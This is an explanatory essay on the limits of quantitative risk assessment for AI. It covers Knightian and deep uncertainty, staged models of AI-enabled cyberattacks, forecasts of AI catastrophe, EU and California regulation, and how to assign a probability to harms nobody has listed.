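# Extreme Uncertainty and the Limits of Quantitative Risk Assessment for AI

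## What a risk assessment of an AI system is, and two ways it can fail

A risk assessment is a structured account of what could go wrong with a system, how likely each case is and how much harm it would do. The nuclear industry did much to develop the quantitative version in the 1970s, when engineers tried to estimate the risk of reactor accidents that had hardly ever happened. Companies and regulators now apply versions of it to AI models. The method still has two old problems. An assessor can leave out a harm because nobody has thought of it, and people who learn of the assessment can act in ways that change the risk.

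### Three questions

Much of the field starts from a definition in the first issue of the journal *Risk Analysis*. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, reduced a risk analysis to three questions. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? The answers fill a table. Each row holds a scenario *s* (one described course of events that leads to harm), its probability *p* and a measure *x* of the damage. The risk, on this definition, is the whole table:

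$$R = \{(s_i, p_i, x_i)\}, \quad i = 1, 2, \ldots, N$$

Kaplan and Garrick preferred "probability and consequence" to the common formula "probability times consequence", because multiplying the two loses information. Hansson (2005), in *The Epistemology of Technological Risk*, compares a 1 in 1,000 chance that 1,000 people die with a 1 in 10 chance that 10 people die. Both come to one expected death, but many people would still treat the first as more serious.

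Writers on AI have mostly kept the same components of risk but disagreed about how to combine them. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) adopts the three-part definition, along with an international safety standard's definition of risk as a "combination" of the probability and severity of harm. The European Union's AI Act also uses the word "combination", and *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) shows that different readings of that word can lead to different results. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for continuously tracking the risk of an AI system, defines AI risk as the expected magnitude of harm over a set period, which involves the multiplication of probability and severity that Kaplan and Garrick warned about.

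The first question can also mislead, because the probability depends on how the assessor words the scenario. Suppose one in ten million conversations with a chatbot ends in serious harm, and people have fifty million conversations with it in a year. Any given conversation is then very unlikely to cause serious harm, but the same chatbot is more than 99% likely to cause it at least once that year, if the conversations are independent.

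### What a developer does before release

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The details of the process vary between companies, but the outline is fairly simple.

Well before a model is ready, the developer picks the abilities that worry it most, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or break into computer systems. For each one, it sets a capability threshold, the level at which it requires extra safeguards or a halt. Once the model exists, the developer runs evaluations, which test what the model can do or tends to do. Testers might give the model a hundred programs with known flaws and count how many it can exploit, or spend weeks trying to talk it into helping with a crime.

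If the results reach a threshold, the developer adds safeguards, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, monitoring what users do with it, or limiting who gets access. Kaplan and Garrick expressed risk as hazard divided by safeguards. In their example, the ocean is the same hazard to everyone, but crossing it is much riskier in a rowboat than in a liner. More safeguards reduce the risk but never bring it to zero. Managers then consider the test results and the safeguards when deciding whether to release the model, to whom, and on what terms.

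Only part of this answers the three questions. Choosing which abilities to worry about roughly answers "what can happen?" An evaluation gives only indirect evidence on "how likely is it?", because showing that a model can write a working attack doesn't show how many people will ask it to. A capability threshold doesn't require a probability, since it depends only on whether the model reaches it.

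Some developers do produce a score. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of the documents in which developers describe their procedures, quotes one framework that rates every hazard from 1 to 64 by multiplying likelihood, severity and "observability". The last factor raises the score of hazards that are hard to notice or predict. The product ranks hazards, but it does not give the probability of harm or the amount of damage.

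### An example: a model that finds software flaws

Suppose a developer has trained a model that is very good at finding flaws in software. Defenders want this skill so they can repair the flaws, and attackers want it so they can exploit them. All the numbers in this example are invented.

In the evaluation the model produces working attacks on 70 of 100 test programs. The developer's capability threshold stands at 50, so the company can't simply ship the model as it is. It has three options:

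- **Full release.** Anyone with an account can use the model, with refusals and monitoring in place.
- **Restricted release.** For the first three months only 40 vetted security firms and maintainers of widely used software get access.
- **Holding back.** Nobody outside the company uses it.

For full release, the assessors write down what could happen in the first year:

| Scenario | Likelihood | Consequence |
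|---|---|---|
| Criminals use the model to break into a string of mid-sized companies | 20% | $250 million |
| An attacker finds a flaw in a program that most of the world's servers run, and exploits it before anyone repairs it | 1% | $5 billion |
| The model, while testing a customer's network, damages a third party's systems by mistake | 10% | $20 million |

The first two rows have the same product, $50 million. A manager who saw only the products would treat them alike, although insurers handle losses like the first every year and the second would disrupt hospitals and payment systems in many countries at once.

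Restricted release and withholding the model each need their own table. Kaplan and Garrick argued, against critics of nuclear power, that anyone who proposes a course of action or inaction should also analyze its risks. If the developer withholds its model, the flaws stay in the software. A rival may have a similar model in six months, and the defenders will have had no head start.

### Where the numbers come from

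The 20% in the first row has some basis, but the 1% in the second may have none. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) drew the classic distinction between "risk", which can be measured, and "uncertainty", which can't. His example of risk is champagne production. The producer can't predict which bottles will burst, but the proportion hardly changes, so Knight treated the breakage as a fixed cost like wages. Fire insurance works the same way across many owners. Both depend on a large group of similar cases. A nearly unique situation has no such group, so any probability someone gives for it is an opinion expressed as a number.

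Knight's "risk" is narrower than Kaplan and Garrick's, which often causes confusion. Writers usually avoid this by keeping "risk" for the broad sense and using "Knightian uncertainty" for cases where nobody can give a well-founded probability. In the example, the 20% has some evidence behind it, because insurers and police forces have records of such break-ins, though only ones carried out with weaker tools. The 1% has very little evidence behind it, because no one has released a model like this before.

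Kaplan and Garrick would still allow a probability here, because they define probability as a degree of confidence. They calibrate it by imagining a blindfolded draw from a basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000. A probability of 0.632 is the confidence you would have that the number drawn will be 632 or lower. If you are equally confident that a horse will win, you can give that probability and others will understand you. On this view, probability is meant for situations where data is scarce.

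The two positions are closer than they look. Knight knew that people express their opinions as odds and act on them, and he thought that for a single isolated decision it makes no practical difference whether the odds are measurable. But the champagne producer can check his estimate by the end of the season, and the assessors have no such check on their unmeasured number. Suppose they wrote 1% in the second row and the true chance is 5%. A year without a disaster has a probability of 99% if the chance is 1% and 95% if it is 5%, so they would learn almost nothing from such a year.

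"Deep uncertainty" is a broader term. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, from the American policy research organisation RAND, applies it when experts or the people affected do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model of how a system works, the probabilities, or how to value the outcomes. In climate policy, a standard example, analysts dispute how strongly the climate will respond, whether anyone can put probabilities on future emissions, and how much weight to give people who are not yet born. For the flaw-finding model, the equivalent dispute would be about how the system works, specifically whether such tools help defenders more than attackers. The answer determines whether wide access raises or lowers the risk, and averaging the two sides' probabilities would hide that disagreement.

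Even there, everyone can name the outcomes in dispute. An unknown possibility is one the assessor has not thought of, or one that does not become possible until later. Hansson, a Swedish philosopher of technology, explains the difference with an explorer who enters an unmapped jungle. She knows there are tigers and poisonous snakes, but can only guess her odds of meeting one. The jungle probably also holds species no one has described, some of them dangerous, and she can't list those. Hansson accuses risk analysts of a "tuxedo syndrome", meaning that they treat new technologies like roulette in a casino, where a fair wheel gives calculable odds, when these technologies are much more like the jungle.

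Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, argues that certain AI technologies present deep uncertainties rather than risks, because nobody can calculate the probability or the impact of the bad outcomes. This isn't true of all AI systems. A company that has run a customer-service chatbot for a year can count its wrong answers, much as a champagne producer counts broken bottles. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* places the difficulty mainly in rare and consequential events, such as the use of an AI system to create a bioweapon. That seems about right, and capability thresholds are meant for the same kind of event.

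### Derbyshire's two sources of the gap

In *Potential Surprise Theory as a Practical and Theoretical Cornerstone*, Derbyshire (2026) explains why even a careful risk assessment is incomplete. An assessor can use only what people know at the time, and Derbyshire gives two reasons why that knowledge leaves out some of what will turn out to matter.

The first is hidden knowledge, meaning relevant facts that are already true when the assessor writes but are discovered only later. In the example, the model might be just as good at attacking the controllers that run water pumps, which the hundred test programs did not include. If so, a better test would have found this at the time of the assessment.

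The second source is later events that create possibilities the assessment could not have included. Six months after release, for example, somebody might build a program that, combined with the model, carries out a kind of attack that neither could manage alone. Earlier testing could not have found this attack because the program did not yet exist.

Some of those later events are responses to the assessment itself. Derbyshire calls this part of the second source "recursivity", though "recursion" is the more common word. People respond to a risk assessment, and their responses can raise or lower the risk that was assessed. If the developer publishes its finding that the model does best against old hospital software, hospitals may hurry to replace that software, or criminals who had never considered hospitals may start attacking them. In the most ordinary case, which everybody wants, the testers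 report a danger, the developer adds a safeguard, and the risk falls.

Derbyshire credits Knight with seeing recursion as central to the most extreme uncertainty, and borrows Knight's phrase "twofold inference" for the reasoning it demands. This stretches Knight's meaning a little. Where Knight introduces the phrase, it means that anyone who acts must infer both what would happen without the action and what change the action will make. It doesn't cover other people's reactions to a published analysis. Knight's work better supports the idea that some uncertainty would remain after any amount of research. Townsend, Hunt and Rady (2024), in *Chance, probability, and uncertainty at the edge of human reasoning*, argue from Knight's published and unpublished writings that he combined people's partial knowledge and subjective beliefs with a real indeterminacy in the world.

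Derbyshire draws his main cases from outside AI. In early 2020, the British government modelled the spread of Covid-19 before ordering a strict quarantine, using estimates of transmission that proved too low. He cites an estimate that acting one week earlier would have saved 23,000 lives. In central banking, regulators reduce a risk in one place, and financial firms looking for a way around the rules make it reappear somewhere else. In the third case, the United States and Israel attacked Iran and may not have considered that Iran would close the Strait of Hormuz in response. His only AI example, a self-driving car with failed brakes, illustrates a different point, the value of inventing a new option when the known ones are all bad.

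So the article gives no evidence that AI risk assessments fail in these ways, and applying its argument to AI requires a separate argument. Hidden knowledge seems the easier failure to establish, since nobody claims to test a model for everything. Recursion is harder because people have to learn of the assessment, or at least see the resulting release decision, and have a motive and the means to respond. Central banking is probably the closest parallel, because there too a clever opponent profits from finding the gap. The model's score of 70 out of 100 will not change because someone published it, but the 1% in the second row might. The size of that change matters too. The developer would probably make the same choice if attackers' reactions raised the figure to 1.2%, but a rise to 10% would mean that the full release had ended the situation described in the table used to justify it.

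## How AI risks are turned into numbers

The 1% in the flaw-finding example was a guess about a whole disaster. Assessors can sometimes do better by splitting a disaster into stages and estimating each one, because some stages have happened often enough for assessors to count them, even if the full sequence never has. In December 2025 SaferAI, a research organisation that works on AI risk management, published a general method for doing this, along with nine models of cyberattacks.

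### Breaking an attack into stages

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe the misuse of AI with four quantities: the number of attackers (*N*), the attempts each makes in a year (*A*), the chance that an attempt succeeds (*P*) and the damage from a success (*D*). Multiplying them gives the expected harm per year:

$$\text{expected annual harm} = N \times A \times P \times D$$

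Suppose 200 criminal groups each attack one company a year, 5% of the attacks succeed, and each success does $20 million of harm. On average, ten attacks succeed each year and do $200 million of harm in total. If an AI model raises the success rate to 7%, an average of fourteen attacks succeed and the total rises to $280 million. The extra $80 million is the marginal risk, meaning the risk the AI model adds.

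The 5% is itself calculated by multiplying the probabilities of an attack's stages. Suppose an attacker has to get into the network (50%), take over more machines (40%), encrypt the important data (50%) and finish before anyone restores the backups (50%). Each figure is the chance that a stage succeeds given that the earlier ones did, so multiplying them is valid even when success at one stage makes the next easier. An AI model that helped only with getting in, and raised that stage from 50% to 70%, would raise the overall probability to 7%.

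Small improvements across the whole attack can raise the total more than a single large one can. If AI made each of the four stages a tenth more likely to succeed, the total would reach about $293 million. If it also brought in a tenth more groups, a tenth more attempts and a tenth more damage per success, the total would be about $390 million, almost double the original. Someone who looked at each test result separately would see only minor gains.

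Attackers often have several routes to the same goal. If route *k* works with probability *P<sub>k</sub>*, and the routes succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one of them works is:

$$P_{\text{success}} = 1 - \prod_{k}(1 - P_k)$$

If two ways into a network each work 30% of the time, and independently, there is a 51% chance that at least one works. But a careful IT department will probably block both and a careless one may block neither, so the second route often adds less than this calculation gives. Modellers normally add a "leak" term for routes they haven't thought of. Murray and colleagues set it to zero for simplicity, so their totals leave out unlisted routes, which they acknowledge exist.

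### Where the estimates come from

For the companion paper on cyberattacks, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) chose nine scenarios, ranging from amateurs sending fraudulent emails to a state stealing secrets. They favoured kinds of attack that had happened before and dropped unrealistic scenarios and near-duplicates. They also kept only scenarios where they expected AI to make a noticeable difference, so the nine can't show how much AI helps the average attacker.

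For each scenario, the SaferAI team first estimated the risk without AI, mostly from records that predate its wide use by criminals. These records are patchy because attackers rarely publish their failures and victims often keep quiet. To test one reviewer's attention, the team secretly altered three of the twelve probabilities they sent him, along with the supporting reasons, and he objected to all three. This is encouraging, but a planted error is easier to catch than an error shared by everyone in the field.

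Murray and colleagues next connected the risk model to results from two benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing AI models. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people for reporting them. No formula converts success on these tasks into the probability of a successful attack, so the researchers relied on expert estimates. They asked experts how likely a criminal group would be to complete a given stage of the attack if it had full access to an AI model and a particular task was the hardest that model could solve. Repeating the question for progressively harder tasks gives a curve from benchmark score to risk. The curve is least reliable for stages that neither benchmark tests, such as deceiving an employee.

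The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They followed a version of the Delphi method, in which people make estimates alone, discuss them, and then estimate again. Each expert had to make 50 estimates for a single scenario, giving a best guess, a low value, a high value and a level of confidence for each. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. One gave a figure that was a third of the pre-AI baseline, perhaps because they had overlooked the baseline.

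The nine experts covered only one of the nine scenarios. For the others, the researchers had a language model play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values. On the scenario that people had also estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average. But their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower, and the resulting increases in total risk differed in some cases by more than a factor of ten. Eight of the nine models therefore depend on simulated experts whose estimates diverged badly from people's in the only scenario where the two could be compared.

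### Carrying the uncertainty through

SaferAI uses Monte Carlo simulation to turn experts' ranges for each input into a range for the total. A computer draws a random value for every input from its range, calculates the total, and repeats this many times. The spread of the totals shows how uncertain the result is. Each draw takes all its values from one expert, so a pessimist's estimates are combined only with each other.

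In the example, suppose three inputs could each be off by a factor of two in either direction: 100 to 400 groups, a success rate of 2.5% to 10%, and $10 million to $40 million of harm. The total is $25 million with every input at its lowest and $1.6 billion with every input at its highest. Suppose also that each range is a 90% interval on a logarithmic scale. If the inputs vary independently, a high value for one will usually coincide with a middling or low value for another, so about 90% of the totals fall between $60 million and $660 million, with an average near $260 million. If the inputs rise and fall together, the same input ranges produce a 90% range of $25 million to $1.6 billion and an average of about $445 million.

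Some of the inputs probably do move together. For instance, a higher success rate should attract more attackers, and Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they don't model this. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, reports that most current models assume independence, usually without justification. Dropping the assumption takes more work, because a model with five inputs has ten pairs to consider and a model with ten inputs has 45.

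SaferAI's simulations, which used the best benchmark scores available in October 2025, showed AI increasing the expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios. Expected harm fell in the other two, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, partly because the experts, simulated by a language model, estimated that current AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. But the simulated experts also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which cut off the high values and lowered the average. Some of the apparent drop in risk was therefore an artefact of how the language model estimated uncertainty.

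Murray and colleagues rightly advise against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage. They also warn that their simulations probably understate total damage when a few rare attacks cause most of it, and recommend modelling those attacks separately. Rankings of defences may be more dependable. Jackson and colleagues point out that two models can give very different estimates of annual damage but the same answer about which defence would reduce it most, which may be all a security team with a fixed budget needs.

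### Coarser bands and connected causes

A less demanding method gives up on precise figures. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, begin with the AI system's capabilities, knowledge and access to tools, and trace how each could lead to harm in society. Their formula for likelihood has three factors:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{capability exists}) \times P(\text{misuse} \mid \text{capability exists}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{misuse})$$

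If the capability certainly exists, someone misuses it with a probability of 2%, and misuse leads to harm 5% of the time, the probability of harm is 0.1%. The assessor replaces that figure with a broad band that spans orders of magnitude, and combines it with a severity level on a scale from marginal to globally catastrophic. This is probably about as much precision as the evidence allows, since twofold errors in three inputs produced an elevenfold range in the ransomware example.

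Jackson and colleagues compare SaferAI's scenario method with a proposal that several of them made earlier in 2026. The proposal estimates the probability that an AI-enabled cyber threat crosses a threshold at which a regulator would step in, for instance by ordering an audit or a pause in deployment. It uses a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and each effect has a table of probabilities for every combination of its causes. The diagram includes both defences and attackers' abilities.

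Such a network can account for a cause that affects several stages. Suppose there is a 50% chance that an AI model is strong at hacking in general. If it is strong, it completes each of two stages 80% of the time, and if it is weak, 20% of the time. Averaged over both cases, each stage succeeds half the time, so treating the stages as unrelated would give a 25% chance of completing both. The correct figure is 34%, because a model that is good at one stage is usually good at the other.

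However, the tables grow quickly with each added cause. An effect with three yes-or-no causes needs eight rows, and one with ten needs 1,024. An expert would have to fill in most of those by judgement. A standard network also can't contain loops, so it can't directly show attackers and defenders responding to each other.

The two approaches overlap, since SaferAI also uses Bayesian networks to combine its estimates. They differ mainly in purpose. A detailed attack chain helps a defender find the stage worth blocking, while a network built around a threshold helps a regulator decide when to act. Members of both teams wrote the workshop paper that compares them, so the comparison is well informed but not independent.

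Participants in the workshop suggested that many current models give lower bounds on risk, because they cover only a fraction of the possible scenarios. This does little harm when the models are used to rank defences. But a regulator who wants assurance that the risk is below a limit needs an upper bound, and adding up the risks from an incomplete list of scenarios can't provide one.

### How much one trial can pin down

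Nobody can test these models against catastrophes that haven't happened. Jackson and colleagues therefore suggest checking individual inputs, for example with randomised trials of how much AI helps people at a particular task. One such trial shows that checking even a single input is hard.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports on 153 novices who attempted laboratory work that models the process of making a virus from genetic material. The researchers assigned 77 to use large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, and 76 to use only the internet. The main measure was whether a participant completed three core tasks in the sequence. Four people in the LLM group did so, compared with five in the internet group. The LLM group was therefore 0.79 times as likely to succeed, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. Because only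 nine people succeeded, the results are compatible with LLMs cutting the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubling it.

The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, though the differences were not statistically significant. Among participants who stayed to the end, 51 of 64 with AI succeeded at growing cells, compared with 40 of 64 without it, and that difference was significant. But leaving out the dropouts weakens the comparison, because the people who stayed in one group may differ from those who stayed in the other. In a later analysis that pooled the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62.

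The ransomware example used the same multiplier of 1.4, which raised the success rate from 5% to 7%. The trial's results don't apply to ransomware, but its interval shows how much one input can change a result. With a multiplier of 0.74 the expected harm is $148 million, and with 2.62 it is $524 million, about 3.5 times as much. With the interval for the main measure, the highest estimate would be eleven times the lowest. This much uncertainty remains after an expensive controlled experiment, and most inputs in published risk models aren't based on an experiment at all. The participants also used AI models from mid-2025, so the estimate was already going out of date when the paper appeared.

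### Published probabilities of catastrophe

The figures that politicians and newspapers see usually concern catastrophe from AI as a whole. Most are people's direct judgements rather than calculations based on a chain of stages. They differ enormously, partly because they refer to different events.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives two sets of figures for nearly the same event, one from the institute's panel of human experts and one from its Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), which takes the median forecast of four leading language models. The institute also cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, of a 25% chance of human extinction. TechTarget reported that 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk in a Delphi study led by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

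| Estimate | What has to happen | By when | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel, Forecasting Research Institute | AI causes a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity | 2030 | 0.3% |
| | | 2050 | 2% |
| AIRO, Forecasting Research Institute | AI is the proximate cause of a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity | End of 2030 | 0.47% |
| | | End of 2050 | 6% |
| MIT-led study, via TechTarget | More than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm | Within five years | Over 10% for 18 of the 24 risks |
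| Amodei, via Forecasting Research Institute | Described as human extinction | Next few decades | 25% |

One person could accept both the expert panel's 0.3% and the MIT study's 10%, because the two estimates use different thresholds for harm. The panel's is a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people, while the MIT study's is one million deaths or $100 billion. Cybercrime already costs hundreds of billions of dollars a year, according to an estimate that Murray and colleagues cite, so AI could cross the financial threshold without killing anyone. The MIT study's figures also assume that things continue on their current course. With better safeguards, only five of the 24 risks stayed above 10%.

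No one can add the 18 risks together either. With exactly a 10% chance of each happening within five years, the chance of at least one happening would be 85% if they were independent, but 10% if they were all consequences of the same bad event.

It's unclear how much Amodei disagrees with the panel. Extinction would include the deaths of 10% of humanity, so anyone who gives extinction by 2050 a 25% chance must give the panel's event a chance of at least 25%, which is at least twelve times the panel's own figure. But Amodei's number may not refer to extinction by 2050. "Human extinction" is the institute's description. Axios, the news site the institute cites, presented the number as his "p(doom)", a slang term that some people use for extinction and others for any very bad outcome. The time frame, "the next few decades", also doesn't specify a date.

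AIRO and the expert panel addressed similar questions, so their estimates can be compared, and they differ mostly on the risk after 2030. Spread evenly over the years, the panel's figures imply a risk of just under 0.1% a year both before and after 2030. AIRO's imply about 0.1% a year until 2030 and nearly 0.3% a year from then until 2050. The four language models' estimates for 2050 also vary, from 1.5% to 7.5%, and the lowest is below the human experts' estimate.

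The institute argues that AIRO should be taken seriously because an AI model matched the best human forecasters on its benchmark in July 2026. That record comes from questions whose answers are now known, and nobody has such a record for catastrophes decades away. Jackson and colleagues also worry that simulated experts belong to the same class of systems whose danger they are estimating, and this is true of AIRO's forecasters too.

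### Whether such numbers deserve any weight

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should not rely on probabilities of human extinction from AI. In their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, which they reissued in 2026, they consider how a forecaster could persuade a sceptic.

One way to estimate a probability is to count similar cases, as Knight's champagne producer could, but there are none for extinction from AI. People have tried comparing it to animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents with many deaths, but these don't show whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which is what the forecast mostly depends on. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this is a matter of degree, since every choice of comparison involves some intuition. Another way is to calculate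 the probability from a trusted theory. Astronomers can roughly do this for asteroid impacts because the system is purely physical, but there is no comparable theory of how societies develop and use AI. That leaves personal judgement, which a sceptic has little reason to share.

Their objection is partly political. If a government restricts the open release of AI models, it owes an explanation to the people and companies that lose out, and a number that nobody can justify is not an explanation. They do not object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel.

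The usual reply is that decisions imply probabilities even if nobody states them. Suppose the developer of the flaw-finding model could spend $50 million on a restricted release that would certainly prevent the $5 billion attack on the world's servers. If it cares only about expected losses and chooses full release to save the money, it is acting as though the chance of the attack is below 1%. Stating the probability lets other people question it.

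This shows that nobody can avoid the issue by refusing to name a number. But it doesn't make the number better founded, and the decision shows only whether the developer's estimate is above or below 1%. A government might also have reasons for acting that can't be expressed as expected losses.

The reply is stronger where people can check a stated probability. Murray and colleagues describe a model that predicts a tenfold rise in damage. If annual losses then don't rise, the modelers have to explain why, whereas someone who predicted a "significant" rise can always claim to have been right. This check works for ransomware, which causes losses every year. It hardly works for the expert panel's 0.3% by 2030 because, as with the 1% in the flaw-finding example, people would learn almost nothing from a few years without a catastrophe. So Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism holds for most extinction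 estimates, but it isn't a reason to stop measuring more ordinary harms.

### What the EU and California require

Regulators have mostly not required a particular kind of number. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models, and a Code of Practice describes how to meet those duties. The Code calls for risk modelling and risk estimation by "state of the art" methods, but Jackson and colleagues note that it doesn't define these methods. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) find little guidance elsewhere, because experts wrote most existing standards for narrower AI systems and scientists have not reached a stable consensus on newer systems.

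Under the Code, a company may express its estimate of a risk as a number or as a level such as "moderate" or "critical". When judging whether the risk is acceptable, it must leave a safety margin for the limits of its tests and for later improvements in the model's abilities. It must update its reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, review it every year and disclose summaries of their assessments. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that the law lets companies design their own risk management because they hold most of the technical expertise. They disclose the evidence for it, and government bodies gain powers to check their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted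 similar legal frameworks.

SB 53 sets numerical thresholds for the size of a harm but not for its likelihood. In Jackson and colleagues' summary, a risk is catastrophic if it could plausibly contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. The $5 billion attack on the world's servers would exceed the damage threshold whether its probability were 1% or 5%, so a developer could identify it as catastrophic without relying on the probability estimate, the weakest number in its table. US aviation regulators, by contrast, require that failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Aircraft makers can support such a claim with long records of how parts fail, but AI developers have no similar records for catastrophic misuse of their models.

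## The harms that nobody has listed

Risk tables, attack chains and Bayesian networks all start from scenarios that somebody has thought of. Kaplan and Garrick imagined a critic who would never be satisfied with a risk analysis because it can't include every scenario the analysts haven't thought of. They answered by adding a row for "other" scenarios. This row is a residual, meaning it covers every scenario not listed, and it is hard to decide what probability to give it.

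### The argument, step by step

Derbyshire takes up this exchange with help from the British economist G. L. S. Shackle, who spent much of his career on decisions that people can make only once. The argument runs as follows:

1. Probabilities over a set of outcomes must add up to one, so the set must be complete.
2. No list of the harms an AI system could do is complete.
3. A residual completes the list.
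4. Nothing fixes the residual's probability.

If all four steps hold, the probabilities of the named harms are in doubt too, because they and the residual, the probability assigned to unlisted harms, must add up to one, and nobody can justify a number for the residual. Shackle called it an "insidious fallacy" to think that a residual solves the problem on its own. He proposed replacing probability with potential surprise, a measure whose values don't have to add up to a fixed total.

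In symbols, the named outcomes are *θ*<sub>1</sub> to *θ*<sub>m</sub>, the residual is *ε*, and Ω is everything that could happen:

$$\Omega = \theta_1 \cup \theta_2 \cup \cdots \cup \theta_m \cup \varepsilon$$

Much of decision theory drops the last term, *ε*. In the 1950s the American statistician Leonard Savage called a closed list of outcomes a "small world", and Derbyshire points out that using one amounts to assuming that *ε* is negligible. That assumption is harmless in roulette, where every outcome can be listed. In *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns*, a paper on how managers make decisions, Feduzi and Runde accept that some problems come with a full list of outcomes but think management decisions rarely do.

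The rule that probabilities must add up to one applies only to outcomes that exclude each other. The three scenarios for full release of the flaw-finding model had chances of 20%, 1% and 10%. These add up to 31%, which is fine because two of them or none could happen in a year. Derbyshire anticipates this reply and accepts that an assessor can give a probability to a single event without assigning probabilities to others, but he objects that the probability would still depend on what people know now. That is a fair objection to the 20%, but it doesn't concern whether the list of scenarios is complete.

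The table's completeness matters when someone uses it to judge how safe the model is overall. If the three scenarios are independent, there is a 71% chance that none of them happens in the first year. A manager could easily read this as a 71% chance of a year without serious harm, but that would be correct only if no unlisted scenario could cause serious harm.

Hardly anyone would claim that a list of AI harms is complete. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) compare AI with medicine. A regulator who worries that a new drug damages the liver already knows what liver damage looks like and how much harm it does, so the open question is how often the drug causes it. Medicine needed more than a century to build the vocabulary, tests and reporting systems behind that knowledge, and AI has nothing comparable yet. Carpenter and colleagues think it is impossible to anticipate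 every path to extreme harm, and they correct an earlier paper on AI evaluations for calling it only difficult.

Strictly speaking, listing every possible harm is impossible for drugs too. Carpenter and colleagues accept that in established fields the possible failures are infinite in theory but usually manageable in practice. How much an incomplete list matters depends on how likely the missing harms are, and they need not be rare. Feduzi and Runde imagine a gambler playing with a seven-sided die who has never heard of such dice. A 7 would astonish her, although it may come up once in every seven throws.

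A harm can also be missing from one list and present on another. Most people had never imagined the attacks of 11 September 2001. Yet Feduzi and Runde note that two years earlier, the North American Aerospace Defense Command had simulated attacks on the World Trade Center and the Pentagon using airliners as missiles.

The remaining claim is that nothing determines the residual's probability. Someone who shares Kaplan and Garrick's view could answer that this is true of any degree of confidence, and that an assessor who is 2% confident of a surprise should write 2%. Some statisticians go further and say that "probability is perfect" for expressing all uncertainty. Flage, Aven and colleagues, in *Concerns, challenges and directions of development for the issue of representing uncertainty*, think this view is defensible when the assessor also makes the decision. Usually, though, somebody else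 uses the assessor's numbers, and that person can't tell a 50% for an ordinary coin from a 50% for a process that nobody knows anything about. Flage and colleagues suggest rating the knowledge behind each number, and calling it weak if, for example, there are no reliable data or nobody understands the process well. The knowledge behind a residual's probability would almost always be rated weak.

People have some basis for estimating the probability of harms that nobody has listed, because they can look at how often they have missed things before. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, mention a proposal by the economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin to base the estimate on such experience. A developer could check how many of its serious incidents appeared in the assessments it wrote beforehand. If 3 out of 20 didn't, 15% would be a better starting point than a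 number somebody picked because it looked small. It would still be a guess about a new model, which may do things that no earlier model could.

### Making room for a new harm

Suppose the assessors next consider releasing the flaw-finding model only to vetted firms and maintainers. They ask what would cause the first serious incident, if there is one. They assign probabilities of 0.60 to accidental damage to a third party's systems, 0.30 to misuse by someone inside a vetted firm, 0.08 to theft of the model, and 0.02 to anything else.

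Then a reviewer points out that the firms could report flaws faster than volunteer maintainers can repair them, and that the details could leak. The assessors judge this at 0.10. The residual holds only 0.02, so the other 0.08 has to come from the named harms. If the assessors cut those in proportion, the result depends on whether they leave anything in the residual:

| Cause of the first serious incident | Before | After, with the residual empty | After, with the residual still at 0.02 |
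|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental damage | 0.60 | 0.551 | 0.539 |
| Misuse by an insider | 0.30 | 0.276 | 0.269 |
| Theft of the model | 0.08 | 0.073 | 0.072 |
| Leak of unrepaired flaws | not listed | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Anything else | 0.02 | 0 | 0.02 |

Setting the residual probability for unlisted harms to zero would imply that the assessors expect no more surprises, even though they have just had one. Keeping it at 0.02 avoids this but requires lowering the probability of every named harm a little further.

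Derbyshire sees such cuts as a defect of probability. The figure for theft has gone down even though nobody has learned anything about thieves, so policymakers may pay less attention to a harm that matters a great deal.

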